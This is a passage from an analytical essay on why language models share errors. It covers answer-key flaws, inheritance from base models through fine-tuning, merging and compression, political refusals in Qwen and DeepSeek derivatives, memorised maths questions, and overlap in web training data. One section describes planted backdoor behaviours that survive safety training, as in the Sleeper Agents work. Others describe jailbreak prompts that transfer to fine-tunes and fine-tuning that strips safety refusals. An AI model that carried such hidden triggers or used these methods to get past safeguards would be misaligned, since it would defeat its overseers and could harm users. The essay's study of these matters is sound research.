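Jo and colleagues' most useful result for open-weight models comes from their analysis of 451 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When they allowed each model two kinds of ability instead of one, the models fell into two clusters. Neither accuracy nor strength in particular subjects explained the clusters. The models' origins, including their contributor and family, were a better match. They conclude that some monoculture exists in this set.

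The models in HELM differed mainly along one dimension, which closely followed accuracy. This result is ambiguous, because the models could be independent once difficulty is taken into account, or all too alike for the method to find a difference. Jo and colleagues suggest that HELM lacks the variety open models would bring, but it includes Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Olmo models, so a lack of open models can't be the whole explanation.

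Two other results suggest that the questions themselves don't fully explain shared errors. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why stronger models are more alike. Their result is weaker evidence about how much of the overall agreement difficulty explains. To account for tempting wrong answers, Tieman and Markou used a null model that estimates, for each question, how often wrong answers from the other models in the study coincide. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs that generated text in more similar ways still shared more wrong answers, after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, averaging about 0.22 in size, but was in the same direction on all ten benchmarks. If shared errors came only from the questions, similarity in how two models write should not predict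 how many errors they share.

### What the cause changes for a backup

A shared gap in training can produce the same figures as the example of the easy and hard questions. Suppose all questions are equally hard, but both models learned from the same flawed text and miss the same 5.9% of questions. On the rest, each errs independently 15% of the time. Each model is still 80% accurate, and the two are both right or both wrong on 76% of questions, including 8% where both are wrong. Nobody could tell from these two models' scores whether the overlap came from differences in difficulty or from a shared gap in training.

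In both cases, when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 40% of the time, compared with 20% if their errors were independent, so a user who needs a backup is equally badly off.

The remedy, however, depends on the cause. If the cause is the flawed text, the user can switch to an equally accurate backup trained on other sources, which cuts joint failures from 8% to 4%. If the cause is difficulty, that switch doesn't help, because the new model is less accurate on the same half of the questions. A backup that is better at hard questions does help, and raising its accuracy on them from 60% to 80% also cuts joint failures to 4%. A user might do better still by giving the model a reliable reference to consult or by sending hard questions to a person.

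Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the same trade-off as a formula. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, the joint failure rate is 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16, or 8%. A less correlated backup lowers this rate unless it is so much less accurate that p₁p₂ grows by at least as much as the correlation term shrinks.

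One study tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether short claims were true, and a pair failed jointly when both models accepted the same false claim. The comparison between families used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

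Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the two models are from the same family. Accuracy explains much of that range. These results may not apply to long written answers, but they are consistent with the small effects of company and architecture that Kim and colleagues found.

### When the answer key is wrong

Some apparent shared mistakes are errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that answers the question correctly is marked as making the same mistake.

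A few errors in an answer key can greatly inflate how often accurate models appear to make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong answer in the key, and two models each know the true answer 90% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options. On the 980 correctly keyed questions, both models err on about 10 and give the same wrong answer on about three. On the other 20, both usually give the true answer and are marked wrong, which adds about 19 joint failures, 16 of them with identical answers. Measured error agreement, the share of joint failures in which the models give the same answer, is then 68%, although the models agree only a third of the time when both are actually wrong. For two models that know the answer 60% of the time, the same 20 questions raise measured agreement only to 35%.

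Incorrect answer keys can therefore make error agreement rise with accuracy, the pattern that worried Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues. They probably add little to the 0.423 figure for the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most models scored below 60% and so made many real errors. They could matter more in HELM, where the best models scored 80% or higher.

Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs*, a summary of research on faulty benchmarks, reports errors in as many as 5% of the problems in GSM8K, a widely used school mathematics benchmark. The errors include ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading problems. After corrections, DeepSeek-R1 moved from the third-lowest score to the second-highest among the models compared.

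*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, June 2026), one of the largest recent studies of joint failure, reported results for 67 hosted and open-weight models from 21 providers. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models were wrong. Chen had estimated from the correlations between pairs of models that this would happen on only about 2% of problems. The higher rate looked like evidence that models across the industry share a blind spot.

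Chen then audited the questions. According to the correction published that September, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), all 17 failures were evaluation errors. In 16 of them, the reference answer was written in a form that the grader couldn't match to any response, such as "x=5" or "864 inches²". In the other, an answer had been cut short. The corrected count was zero out of 330.

Other results in the study changed in the same way. Chen had also taken graduate-level science questions and removed the answer options. In the June version, every model failed the same 10 of the 79 questions. Most of those 10 made no sense without their options, and at least one model correctly answered each of the 54 questions that did make sense. After the audit, the only question that every model failed was one of 124 from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and independent raters thought it was ambiguous.

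Each of the 330 questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 67 models. This is good evidence that there are currently very few questions with checkable answers that every leading model gets wrong, although the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. It is weaker evidence about any particular backup model, because a question counts as a failure only if all 67 models get it wrong, and the best model alone got 98.8% of the mathematics problems right. Two small open-weight models could still often fail together.

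The audit doesn't affect Chen's mathematical point that how often pairs of models err together doesn't determine how often a whole group does. Suppose three models each err on half of the questions, and every pair errs together on a quarter of them, just as independent models would. All three might err together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Assessing the risk of relying on three models therefore requires counting the questions that all three get wrong.

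Models can make very similar mistakes even when they rarely all fail the same question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law, and at least one of them was right on 98.4% of the questions. But when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was less accurate than the best single model. The study attributes this to shared misconceptions and attractive wrong options. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, as in any benchmark.

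The format of a test can also make models appear to share errors. Some models favour a particular answer letter when they are unsure, and two that favour the same letter will agree for a reason unrelated to knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain letters. This pattern stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every rotation, very little was left to explain. Most of that remainder came from the same small model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

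Some shared errors can be established without an answer key, so mistakes in the key can't explain them. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one had to be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims contradicts itself, and two models that both do so share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. Contradictions alone, without an answer key, showed that at least 11% were false.

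The method gives only a minimum, because it finds no contradiction when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### Forecasts and open-ended answers

Researchers have also tested models on tasks that are closer than exam questions to what people ask of them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older hosted models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of events in 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro describes the three as a single oracle with noise. The correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

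That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two models' errors on the same question both contain the same outcome, so they are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. If two forecasters pick numbers between 0 and 1 at random and half of the events happen, the correlation between their errors is 0.75, almost the same as the 0.77 for the three models. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the human studies calculated errors in the same way.

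A better sign of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

A similar problem affects Kim and colleagues' third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They measured each model's errors against human ratings and found a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of a typical pair of models from different companies. Any quirk in a human rating affects every model's error, so part of that correlation could come from the human raters.

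Open-ended requests often have no right answer, so researchers measure how similar models' responses are. Kim and colleagues report that Wenger and Kenett (2025) found models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. Jiang and colleagues' work on an "Artificial Hivemind" (2025) also found that different models' open-ended responses are substantially similar in meaning. This similarity matters to someone who wants fresh ideas from a second model, but it doesn't measure shared error. Tieman and Markou, who build on Jiang and colleagues' work, found that once they accounted for how two models generate their text, a greater difference in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers.

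## What a fine-tuned model keeps from its base model

Checking which of a base model's faults remain in its derivatives is a more direct way to study the effect of shared weights. Memorised test questions and badly learned tokens tend to remain, while political restrictions remain in only some derivatives.

### What happens to the weights

Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the base model's weights. The training program shows the model an example, such as a question with a good answer, and the model assigns a probability to each token of that answer. The program then calculates a loss, which is high when the right token got a low probability:

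loss = −log p(right token)

A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01. Next, the program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for thousands or millions of examples.

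Fine-tuning makes the largest corrections where the model was most wrong. The correction to the right token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so it is 90 times as large at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.99. The loss also covers only the training examples. If a dataset about contract law contains no chemistry, no training step directly corrects the model's chemistry mistakes. Those mistakes may still change as a side effect, because the model uses the same weights for many subjects, but there is no particular reason for them to improve.

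Many developers save money by training an adapter instead of all the weights. The usual kind, a low-rank adapter, leaves each original weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Each has 65,536 numbers, so the developer trains 131,072 in total, or 0.8% of the original count.

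The product BA has the same dimensions as W₀, so it can change every number in the matrix. But the matrix A reduces the 4,096 numbers entering the layer to 16, and the adapter's output depends only on those 16. If all 16 are zero for some input, the layer gives the same output for that input as it would in the base model. A developer can add BA to W₀ and publish the sum. The file is then as big as the base model's, so no one can tell from its size how little training went into it.

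### How much of the base each kind of derivative keeps

| Derivative | What its maker changes | What remains of the base |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | Potentially every weight | Depends on the amount of training, from a few hundred examples to billions of tokens of new text |
| Adapter | Only the added matrices | All the original weights, with a restricted change on top |
| Merge | Combines the weights of several models | All of the base if the parents share one, plus part of each parent's changes |
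| Compressed copy | Rounds or removes weights | Nearly all behaviour, but small changes from earlier fine-tuning may be distorted |

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. If two fine-tunes of one base model have weights W₀ + D₁ and W₀ + D₂, where W₀ is the base model's weights and D₁ and D₂ are the changes from fine-tuning, their average is W₀ + ½D₁ + ½D₂. The merged model keeps all of the base weights and half of each set of changes. If only one fine-tune corrected a fault in the base model, the merged model has half of that correction, which may or may not be enough to fix the fault because a model's answers don't change in proportion to its weights.

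Compression can also interfere with a correction. Suppose an 8-bit format allows 256 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, about 0.008 apart. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.001 to 0.003, both values round to the same number and the change disappears. Other weights cross a rounding boundary and move by a full step, so compression makes the total change less exact rather than erasing it. Real formats use better-chosen spacing, which reduces the problem.

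### Wrong facts and biases

Meta's Llama 3.2 vision model is an extreme case of inherited mistakes and makes almost the same errors as the text-only Llama 3.1. Meta added the image-handling parts without changing the language model's weights, so the two are nearly the same model on text questions. An ordinary fine-tune probably shares fewer errors with its base, though more than the small average increase in shared errors from a common architecture would suggest. The number should depend on how much its fine-tuning data covers the facts the base got wrong.

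The evidence on biases is more direct. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number in the question influence an estimate. A few were social, including stereotyping and favouring one's own group. Each score compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one containing the biasing element. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no systematic effect.

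The team fine-tuned two base models, the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each combination three times, with different random seeds. The base model mattered more to the biases than the instruction data did. Models with the same base were on average 11% closer in their bias scores than models with different bases, while sharing a dataset made them only 4% closer. The same pattern appeared in other people's full fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

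Fine-tuned models do cluster by base model, but only weakly. The silhouette score, which measures how clearly items fall into groups and has a maximum of 1, was 0.104 for models grouped by base, 0.028 for models grouped by dataset, and 0.014 for random groups. Even the groups sorted by base therefore overlapped a great deal. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so we can't tell from this result how much of the effect comes from the pretraining text.

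Some of these biases were almost absent before fine-tuning. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the raw OLMo model scored 0.04 and the raw T5 model −0.03. Their developers' fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50, respectively. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most OLMo-based models stayed negative and most T5-based models stayed positive. The base model seems to have influenced the direction of the bias after fine-tuning, although testing the base model alone would have shown almost no bias.

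Post-training can also add a bias that later derivatives inherit. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on prompts with a misleading cue, which can trigger biases such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user). In four of the five, the base version changed its answer only 0.2 to 4% as often as the tuned version. In Qwen2.5-7B, the base version changed more answers than the tuned version (5,580 compared with about 3,680).

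The release a derivative starts from therefore affects whether it inherits these biases. Two fine-tunes of the same instruction-tuned model start with the same sycophancy. A developer who starts from the raw pretrained model usually avoids it at first but may introduce it during post-training.

### Political restrictions in derivatives of Chinese models

Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "socialist core values", and Chinese developers train their models to refuse some political questions or to give the government's position. Models fine-tuned from these might keep that behavior. It is useful for studying inheritance because it is unusual in models developed elsewhere, so a derivative that shows it probably got it from a Chinese model.

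In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) put 300 politically sensitive questions to 25 open-weight models, using a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published for checking regulatory compliance. They counted an answer as a refusal or hedge if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot answer" or "as an AI language model". The 17 Chinese models refused or hedged on an average of 40.7% of the questions, compared with 5.8% for four Llama models. Four Qwen derivatives made by Japanese companies had rates of 0%, 0%, 11% and 35.7%.

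Two of the four derivatives had therefore lost the refusals completely, while one was close to the average Chinese model. It isn't clear why they differ. All four had continued pretraining on Japanese text, so that step alone can't explain it. The researchers withheld the models' names, so readers can't compare each derivative with its own base. The Qwen models they tested ranged from 29.7% to 67%.

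The counts are also an imperfect measure of political restriction. Many of the questions ask for help with tasks such as spreading false information, which a model might refuse for ordinary safety reasons. Llama 2 13B, which isn't derived from a Chinese model, refused 21.3% of the questions. Counting phrases can also miss answers that repeat the official position. The derivative with the 11% rate called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China" in one answer, without any obvious refusal.

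The restrictions seem to enter mostly after pretraining. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the raw Qwen2.5 model to reproduce the internal activity of its instruction-tuned version on harmless prompts, then looked for topics on which the two still differed. Of all the groups of topics tested, they differed most on politically sensitive Chinese ones. In the same comparison for Llama 2, the difference on those topics was below the average for harmless topics. This suggests that a derivative of the raw Qwen model inherits fewer restrictions than a derivative of the instruction-tuned one, though the comparison doesn't show that the raw model has none.

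Developers have also tried to remove the restrictions. The search company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 restricted topics and released the result as R1-1776. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the company tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, in which R1-1776 gave no restricted answers to 10,030 English prompts that had all drawn them from R1.

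The removal may have made the model somewhat less accurate. When Naseh and colleagues compared R1-1776's answers with unrestricted answers from the original R1, one AI judge rated the original more accurate in 58% of cases and another in 62.5%. In one example, R1-1776 wrongly described a Chinese activist as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. So a derivative can lose its base model's refusals but make errors that the base model didn't.

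A restriction removed by fine-tuning can also return in a compressed copy of the model. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776, which descends from Llama by way of a DeepSeek model. At full precision, the model refused none of ten groups of topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, but a copy compressed to 8 bits refused all ten. Rounding may have disturbed the changes from Perplexity's training, but the test doesn't establish the cause. Although the result covers only one model and one kind of compression, it matters for backups because many people run compressed copies, and tests of the original may not hold for those copies.

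Other attempts have had better results. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how researchers edited or compressed R1 to remove the parameters most closely linked to the restrictions. Unlike ordinary rounding, this kind of compression removes selected parameters. The resulting models answered political questions without refusing and largely kept their benchmark scores. Earlier, Willison (2024) relayed an informal test in which some Dolphin fine-tunes of Qwen 2 appeared to have few or none of Qwen 2's restrictions.

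Results also depend on the language of the prompts. When Naseh and colleagues translated theirs, the original R1 gave restricted answers to 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. In the test that Willison relayed, Qwen 2 gave over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English. A derivative that seems unrestricted in one language therefore needs testing in the others its users speak.

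A restriction inherited from base weights is easy to confuse with one learned from a teacher's outputs. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash did not pick up DeepSeek's restrictions. But that model was built on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and its training data contained no politically sensitive Chinese content, according to *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, a post by CTGT, the company that ran the test. The test therefore provides little evidence about derivatives of Chinese weights, and CTGT planned a separate one with a Qwen base.

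### Tokens the base model barely learned

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary from strings that are common in a sample of text. They may then train the model on a different mix of text, in which some of those strings almost never occur. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and the vector of a token that rarely appears in training stays close to its random starting point. If a prompt contains that token, the model may misread it or produce nonsense.

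*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents ways to find these poorly trained tokens automatically and reports them in many of the open-weight models of the time. The title refers to a well-known example, a Reddit username that had become its own token in older OpenAI models.

A derivative almost always keeps its base model's tokenizer, because the weights only work with that numbering of tokens. Fine-tuning does little to fix tokens the base model didn't learn well. If a token doesn't occur in the new training data, the model gets no examples from which to learn what it means, and many adapters leave the whole table of token vectors unchanged. Derivatives are therefore likely to share the base model's failures on these tokens almost exactly. The strings that cause them are rare, so most users will never encounter one.

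Sharing a tokenizer has less effect when two models don't share weights, because each model's training text determines which tokens in the shared vocabulary it learns badly.

### Memorised test questions

Base models also memorise some of their pretraining text, including published test questions with their answers. The best-studied case is Qwen's memorisation of mathematics questions, which researchers discovered through experiments that used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers.

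In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with useless rewards in place of correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. It gained 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards, 21.4 with random rewards and 24.1 with rewards for particular wrong answers. Llama and Olmo models gained little from the useless rewards, and some got worse. The training method was the same, so the difference had to come from the starting models.

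Shao and colleagues think the training brought out a way of reasoning that Qwen had learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a short program as part of its reasoning, which it can't run. It did this in 65% of its answers before the training and in more than 90% afterwards. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. In the revised version of their paper, they show how even random rewards can have this effect, because a detail of the training algorithm favours whatever the model was already likely to do.

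If those two accuracy rates stayed the same, the change in style can't explain the whole gain. Using code in every answer would have raised the model's accuracy only from 49.4% to 60.9%, or 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. The rest would have to come from higher accuracy within each style.

Memorisation is another possible source. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could complete the text word for word:

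| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests were too recent for the Qwen2.5 models to have seen them in training. Being good at mathematics doesn't help a model guess the exact wording of an unseen question, so the table is strong evidence that the Qwen models had memorised many questions from the older tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

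Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. They conclude that memorisation was the main cause of the earlier gains. Their case is good but not quite complete, because long arithmetic expressions differ from the word problems in MATH-500, and an approach that helps with one might not help with the other.

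Yan, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026) support the memorisation explanation with evidence from inside the model. They found layers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B that seemed to retrieve stored answers, and could raise or lower its scores on the memorised tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers. But they treated every question that went from wrong to right during training as memorised, and the model could have solved some of them by changing its working style instead.

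Both explanations trace the gains to something the Qwen models learned before reinforcement learning began. For someone comparing possible backups, memorisation is the bigger concern. Derivatives of a Qwen model can all score well on an old mathematics test because their base model had seen the questions, then all do worse on new problems. Comparing more of these derivatives won't reveal the inflated scores, but a recent test or a model from another family might.

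Yan and colleagues found the same memorisation in two generations of Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B. The two Qwen models have different weights, so the most likely explanation is that Alibaba reused some pretraining text.

### Hidden behaviours

A developer, or someone who tampers with its training data, could also plant a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue. If the behaviour survived fine-tuning, the same cue would trigger it in many derivatives, including those of companies that did not know about it.

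Some of these behaviours will probably survive fine-tuning, because the loss doesn't measure how the model responds to a cue that never appears in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning might still weaken the response by accident, just as it might change the model's recall of an unrelated fact.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models made by Anthropic to behave badly when given a particular cue, then put them through standard safety training. The bad behaviour often persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes made the models better at recognising the real cue, which made the problem harder to find. These experiments show that a planted behaviour can survive further training, but they don't measure how often one would survive the many kinds of fine-tuning that people apply to open models.

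They also do not show that any popular base model contains a backdoor. American officials worry about hidden backdoors in Chinese models, but Albergotti writes that there is no solid evidence that they exist. The known political restrictions differ from hidden backdoors because anyone can trigger them by asking about the topic.

A planted behaviour is easier to find with a clean model for comparison. The method that picked out Chinese political topics in Qwen2.5 needed both the base and instruction-tuned versions, and it worked because the test prompts included those topics. A behaviour tied to an obscure cue would be much harder to find this way. If someone had planted the behaviour before the base model's release, both versions might contain it, and comparing them could fail to reveal it.

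### What fine-tuning changes

A fine-tuned model partly inherits its base model's weaknesses to attack. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that hostile prompts that work on a released model are more likely to work on its fine-tunes than prompts found on unrelated models are. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that full fine-tuning often breaks this transfer for hostile images, although the underlying weakness can remain.

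Fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* (2024). A dataset of helpful answers trains the model to comply and may contain no refusals, in which case nothing in the training preserves the refusals the base model had learned. Because each developer uses different data, the resulting safety gaps are likely to differ between derivatives.

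A small amount of fine-tuning data can change a particular behaviour. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with 30 restricted answers about Taiwan added. The second model gave restricted answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. The effect spread to other sensitive Chinese topics, but scores on three reasoning tests hardly changed. Two derivatives could therefore get similar benchmark scores but behave very differently on one subject.

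Chance also affects a fine-tuned model's biases. In experiments by Itzhak and colleagues, some biases nearly disappeared with one random seed and were much stronger with another, although the base model and the data were the same. Even after averaging three runs, the correlation between the team's bias scores and those of the developers' own fine-tuned models was only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The scores differed partly because the team used adapters and, for T5, a smaller dataset.

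Differences between derivatives help an organisation that acts on a request only when both models comply, but hurt one that lets users choose between the models. Suppose a base model refuses 100 dangerous requests, and each of two derivatives has lost the refusal for 20 of them. If they lost the same 20, both comply with those 20. If the losses are independent, only about four requests get past both derivatives, but about 36 get past at least one.

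## How overlapping training text produces the same errors

If two developers train models on the same web pages, and those pages repeat a mistake or leave out a subject, the models may fail on the same questions even though they share no weights.

### How web pages become training data

Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a non-profit project that copies part of the public web about once a month. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who work for the Common Crawl Foundation, write in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that each crawl covers 2 to 3 billion web addresses. They report that these crawls supplied the web text for GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM, and for public datasets such as C4, RefinedWeb, Dolma, FineWeb and DCLM. Developers then add other sources, such as Wikipedia and public code, which also overlap. Three older datasets, RedPajama, The Pile and The Stack, include code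 from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023).

*GneissWeb* (2025) describes how the makers of FineWeb turned web crawls into training data. They extracted the text from each page's HTML, used a blocklist to drop adult sites, and kept pages that a classifier labeled as English. They also dropped pages that looked low-quality, such as those with many repeated or very short lines, and removed near-duplicates within each crawl.

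FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens from 96 web crawls, according to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025). A smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier selected for their educational value. Two separate open models, Lucie-7B and SmolLM2, were both trained on FineWeb-Edu. The classifier learned from ratings by Meta's Llama 3 70B, so if Llama's ratings were too low for a subject, both models may have been trained on less text about it.

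Researchers measure overlap between datasets with the same method that developers use to remove near-duplicates, which is usually MinHash. It breaks each document into short overlapping strings. The similarity s of two documents is the number of strings they share divided by the number that occur in either. A hash function turns every string into a number, and the program keeps the lowest number for each document. Two documents have the same lowest number with probability s. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers the multilingual version of FineWeb, describes a setup with 14 groups of eight hash functions. Two documents become possible duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group:

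chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance that the method matches two pages is 92% if their similarity s is 0.8, but 5% if s is 0.5. It therefore finds copies and lightly edited versions but misses pages that make the same claim in different words.

### How much text the datasets share

The measured overlap between English datasets is lower than their common origin might suggest. *Zyda-2* (2024) combined four public datasets, including DCLM and a version of FineWeb-Edu, and found that duplicates across them made up about 11% of the tokens.

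Training sets built from the same web crawl can contain different pages because developers extract and filter the text differently. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same crawled pages through three text extraction programs and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one program, only 39% passed with more than one. FineWeb, DCLM and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC each use a different one of the three programs. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the quality filters from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM on a single crawl, and only 368 websites appeared in both filters' top 1,000.

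There seems to be more overlap in other languages. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, combined the main public datasets for three languages and looked for documents that several of them contained:

| | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets combined | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Tokens before removing duplicates | 301 billion | 307 billion | 130 billion |
| Tokens after removing duplicates | 178 billion | 168 billion | 76 billion |
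| Of these, tokens found in at least two datasets | 54 billion (30%) | 56 billion (33%) | 27 billion (36%) |

Some of this overlap comes from copying between datasets. CulturaX, for instance, combines two earlier datasets. A dataset that shares little with the others need not be worse for training. When Alrashed and Orabona removed duplicates across all seven Arabic datasets, ArabicWeb24 kept 94% of its documents, and it was also the best single Arabic dataset for training a model.

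All these comparisons cover public datasets. Most open-weight developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can only infer how much of Qwen's training text is also in Llama's.

### Different pages, same claim

Two datasets that share few pages can still share many errors, because the same error can appear on many pages. Suppose two developers each keep a random 10% of the web. Only 10% of the first developer's pages are also in the second's dataset. An error that appears on a single page has a 1% chance of being in both datasets. But if 50 pages repeat the error, each dataset has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one of them, and the chance that both do is 99%.

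Separate filtering therefore protects well against an error on one obscure page but almost not at all against a popular misconception. Most real filters favour similar kinds of writing, so they aren't independent, and the protection against rare errors is probably weaker than in this example.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, so pretraining alone does not correct a popular misconception. If 70% of the pages that answer a question give the same wrong answer, a model that predicts those pages well will give that answer a probability of about 70%. A second model trained on a different sample of pages will learn roughly the same probability. Post-training may correct the answer in one model, both or neither.

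Kim and colleagues had no variable for training data in their main regressions, so it is harder to say how many of models' shared errors come from overlapping training text.

### Text that every dataset lacks

Models can also make the same errors because their developers all lacked the same text. Paris and colleagues point out that no filter can recover a page that Common Crawl never fetched. Two developers with different filters will both miss it unless they run their own crawls or get the text elsewhere.

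*RefinedGAW* (2026) suggests how large such a gap can be. It compares documents from a crawl of German academic websites with widely used German datasets, including the German part of FineWeb2. For 88% of the documents, those datasets contained neither the same web address nor a near-duplicate text. The collection therefore offers a lot of new text for training new models, but models whose German comes from the standard datasets have probably all missed most of these documents. They may still have learned the same facts from other pages.

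Filters can also create gaps, particularly in languages other than English. Alrashed and Orabona note that C4's rules reject lines without English end punctuation, which informal Arabic text often lacks. Another widely used set of filters requires text to contain common English words. Developers who reuse these rules without adapting them will all lose much the same text. Alrashed and Orabona measured overlap in the text, but not whether the resulting models give the same wrong answers.

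Li and colleagues tested how missing text affects a model. They extracted the text of web pages containing data tables with each of the three programs, and made each program's output 20% of the training data for otherwise similar models with 7 billion parameters. They then asked the models questions about tables from Wikipedia. The model trained on text from DCLM's program scored 11.9%, compared with 3.7% for FineWeb's and 1.6% for Nemotron-CC's, which generally deletes tables. A model with no special table data scored 1.1%, even with twice as much training.

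The choice of program made little difference on standard tests of general language ability. A developer who checked only those tests could easily miss the problem, as could someone comparing two backups with the same gap.

### Insecure code

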